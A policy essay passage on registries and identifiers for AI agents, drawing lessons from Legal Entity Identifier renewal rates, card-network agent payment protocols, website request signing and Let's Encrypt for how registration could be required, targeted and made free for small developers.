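Comparisons between countries support the theory less well. Of the 24 jurisdictions in the Financial Stability Board's table, 12 had made renewal compulsory for at least some uses. Their renewal rates averaged 68 per cent, against 64 per cent in the other 12. The United States was in the compulsory group with a rate of 46 per cent, and Japan was in the other with 92 per cent. The table therefore gives only weak support to the review's claim that renewal was significantly lower where there was no mandate. National averages are a crude test, though, because a rule that covers a few uses may affect only a small share of a country's LEIs.

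Japan's high renewal rate may partly reflect foreign rules. JPX, the stock exchange group that issues LEIs there, notes that American and European rules require them in reports of financial transactions, so Japanese firms that trade with those markets need one. Selection may also play a part, because where registration is voluntary, the companies that would have forgotten to renew may never register. Japan has about 13,000 active LEIs, while India has 369,000, up from about 5,000 in early 2018. India's renewal rate fell as its total grew, perhaps because the rules reached smaller companies. But selection can't be the whole explanation, since Brazil did not require anyone to get an LEI either, and its renewal rate in 2019 was 41 per cent.

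Some companies also let their registrations lapse because they forget to renew. LEI Worldwide finds that the person who registered has often changed jobs, so reminders go to an inbox nobody reads, or that the only login belonged to someone who has left. It reports that its own clients renew 87 per cent of the time and credits its software, which tracks the dates and reminds a whole team. Clients who pay for such a service may have been more careful to begin with. LEI Worldwide also notes that a large issuer, GMEI Utility, closed in 2023 and left companies with issuers they had not chosen. The closure may have added to the lapses, but it can't explain the American lapse rate of 46 per cent four years earlier.

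Forgetfulness and a lack of consequences could both explain overdue renewals, because people are more likely to forget a renewal when missing it doesn't affect them. Evidence from European derivatives suggests that the most effective consequence is one a company faces whenever it uses the identifier. For agents, a payment provider would check before each large purchase that the operator had confirmed its details within the past year. The bicycle company would then discover an overdue renewal the next time it placed a large order for inner tubes.

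### Who could require AI identifiers

Chan and colleagues identify three groups with both a reason to want AI identifiers and some means of getting operators to use them.

To investigate fraud and other harm, governments could require banks and similarly important services to obtain an identifier from any AI system that makes a large transaction. Under MiFID II, the state likewise regulates some 10,000 investment firms instead of their clients, who may number in the millions.

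Service providers, such as merchants and telephone companies, want less abuse. They could offer plugins, which connect agents directly to their services, only to agents with identifiers. Plugins were especially useful in 2024, when agents had trouble using ordinary web pages. Agents have since become much better at this, so access to a plugin gives them less reason to register. Chan and colleagues also point out that anyone could write a plugin that doesn't ask for an identifier. They therefore suggest restricting the service itself, for instance by limiting how fast visitors without identifiers can use it. If a parts merchant limited each such visitor to one order a minute, people would hardly notice, but a purchasing agent stuck in a loop could place only 60 orders an hour instead of 720. A provider could also require an identifier from visitors who fail a test meant to distinguish people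 from machines. Chan and colleagues regard this as an interim measure because AI systems keep getting better at passing such tests.

The third group is everyone else who deals with an agent. A large company could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, and a person's AI assistant could warn about them, as browsers warn about websites without encryption. Most websites adopted encryption even though no central authority forced them to.

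However, the first parts merchant to turn away unidentified agents will lose those agents' orders to competitors. Banks avoided this problem under MiFID II because the rule applied to all of them on the same day. Merchants could agree on a common date, much as publishers joined together to found Crossref, or wait for a company that serves them all to set the rule.

### What gatekeepers ask for today

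The card networks are the strongest candidates, because they already set rules for millions of merchants. According to GLEIF, Visa's and Mastercard's schemes for AI agents have handled live payments since December 2025. Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with companies including Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe. Google announced its own protocol in 2025, under which a user either confirms each purchase or approves rules for the agent to follow.

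| Gatekeeper | What it asks for | What an agent can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Approval by Visa, and signed requests to merchants | Try an ordinary card payment |
| Mastercard | Registration, and a substitute card number tied to the agent | Try an ordinary card payment |
| Google's protocol | A signed mandate from the user | Use a merchant's other payment methods |
| Websites | A name, and on some sites a signature | Visit as if it were a person, unless the site detects it |
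| Journals | Human authors, and disclosure of AI use | Not appear as an author in any case |

Live payments show that the card schemes work, but not how many agents or merchants have joined. The bicycle company doesn't have to join either scheme, since its agent can type a card number into a checkout page and the network can't easily tell whether a person or an agent typed it. The x402 protocol for small payments requires far less, since a program needs only a funded digital wallet to use it.

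The card networks could apply much more pressure without banning anything. In October 2015, they made American merchants without chip-card terminals liable for certain fraud losses that customers' banks had previously covered, and many merchants then bought terminals. The networks could likewise make merchants bear the loss on disputed orders from unidentified agents, but they would first need a reliable way to tell that an agent had placed the order.

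Websites have traditionally relied on automated visitors to give their names honestly. Chan and colleagues note that an attacker can copy another system's name. In 2025 Cloudflare, which screens traffic for a large share of the world's websites and also worked on Visa's protocol, began to support a stronger check, in which an operator publishes a public key on its own domain and its software signs each request. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was an early user. The signature establishes which operator sent the visitor, but each website's owner decides how to treat visitors that don't sign.

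Since 2023 the main publishers have refused to list AI systems as authors and have told human authors to disclose their use of AI. A journal or preprint server may therefore require an ORCID iD from the person who submits a paper, but it has no use for an identifier for the AI that helped write it. This leaves nobody to require registration with AICID, the scheme for AI scientists. A researcher who registers an AI and names it as an author will have the paper sent back, but might have got it published by not mentioning the AI.

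Shopping agents face a milder version of the same penalty. If a merchant blocks all automated visitors, an agent that identifies itself can't place an order, but one that passes for a person can. Registration will not spread until merchants treat identified agents at least as well as undeclared ones, for example by letting them order in bulk.

### Agents that will not register

The most common objection to registration is that fraudsters won't register, so the registry will mostly list honest operators, who were never the problem. Chan and colleagues accept that no identifier can wholly prevent misuse. A scammer can use a provider that issues no identifiers, run a model at home or borrow someone else's identifier. A registered agent can also buy something and pass it on, as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager.

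A missing identifier can be a warning only when most honest agents have one. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a merchant, and fraudsters run ten of them and have registered none of those ten.

| Share of honest agents registered | Honest agents without an identifier | Fraudulent agents without one | Fraudulent share of unregistered agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 891 | 10 | 1% |
| 90% | 99 | 10 | 9% |
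| 99% | about 10 | 10 | about 50% |

A merchant that refuses unregistered agents turns away 89 honest customers for every fraudster in the first case, and one for every fraudster in the last. A strict registration requirement is therefore a bad way to launch a registry, though it may be reasonable later. By then some fraudsters will have registered too, through shell companies or stolen keys, so the real figures would be less clear-cut.

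The objection also overlooks harm caused by honest operators whose agents malfunction. The bicycle company never meant to order forty boxes of inner tubes or flood merchants with cancelled orders. These operators have some reason to register, since they would want a merchant to be able to reach them before the damage grew.

### Small and open developers

Requirements can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that someone who runs an agent without a laboratory's service could lose access to websites, or have to use such a service to get an identifier. They add that identified agents might deal mainly with one another, leaving everyone else at a serious disadvantage. The retired mechanic who searches for old bicycle parts with a downloaded model could struggle to get approval from a card network whose procedures suit large companies.

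Chan and colleagues would limit requirements to services where an AI system can do serious damage, such as large payments and contact with people by telephone or message. The LEI's record supports this approach, because it shows that a well-targeted requirement can affect a small minority of companies and still cover most of the money. Few companies had an LEI in 2019, but in most of the jurisdictions the Financial Stability Board reviewed, LEIs identified the reporting party for close to 100 per cent of the value of privately negotiated derivatives.

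A threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. An agent could easily split a £1,600 order into four orders of £400. India's rule on cross-border payments partly addresses this problem. Companies need an LEI for a transaction of 500 million rupees or more, and once a company has one, the Reserve Bank of India requires its bank to report the LEI for every cross-border transaction, however small. Merchants could apply their threshold to a month's total orders to one address or from one card, so that splitting an order wouldn't avoid it. Telephone companies would need to count calls instead, because a single call from an agent does little harm but ten thousand may do a lot.

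The mechanic will still need an identifier occasionally, and Chan and colleagues suggest making it free and automatic to get one, as Let's Encrypt did for website certificates. Before that service opened in 2015, many website owners had to buy a certificate and install it by hand. Now a program on the website's computer can request one from Let's Encrypt, which replies with a challenge that only someone in control of the site can complete, such as placing a certain file at a certain address. If the program passes, it receives the certificate and installs it. Software for running agents could similarly create a key when it is installed, prove that it holds the key and receive an identifier.

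Let's Encrypt had been offering free certificates for more than two years when Google's Chrome browser began labeling all unencrypted sites "not secure" in July 2018. By then, a small website could avoid the label in a few minutes. Card networks and merchants could similarly wait to restrict agents that lack an identifier until a hobbyist can easily get one.

Anyone can get a free identifier, including fraudsters. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a website, not that the applicant is honest, and criminals use its certificates on fake banking sites. A blocked agent could also get a new identifier every minute. Merchants would have to limit agents with free identifiers to small orders at first, as they would any agent without a history, and could ask for a verified operator before accepting larger ones.

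Automatic renewal prevents a registration from lapsing because its owner forgot a reminder. Let's Encrypt's standard certificates have lasted 90 days, which encouraged owners to let software renew them. But an agent's software could keep renewing its identifier for years after the mechanic had forgotten that the agent was running. The registry would still need an occasional reply from the mechanic, and should suspend the identifier if none came.
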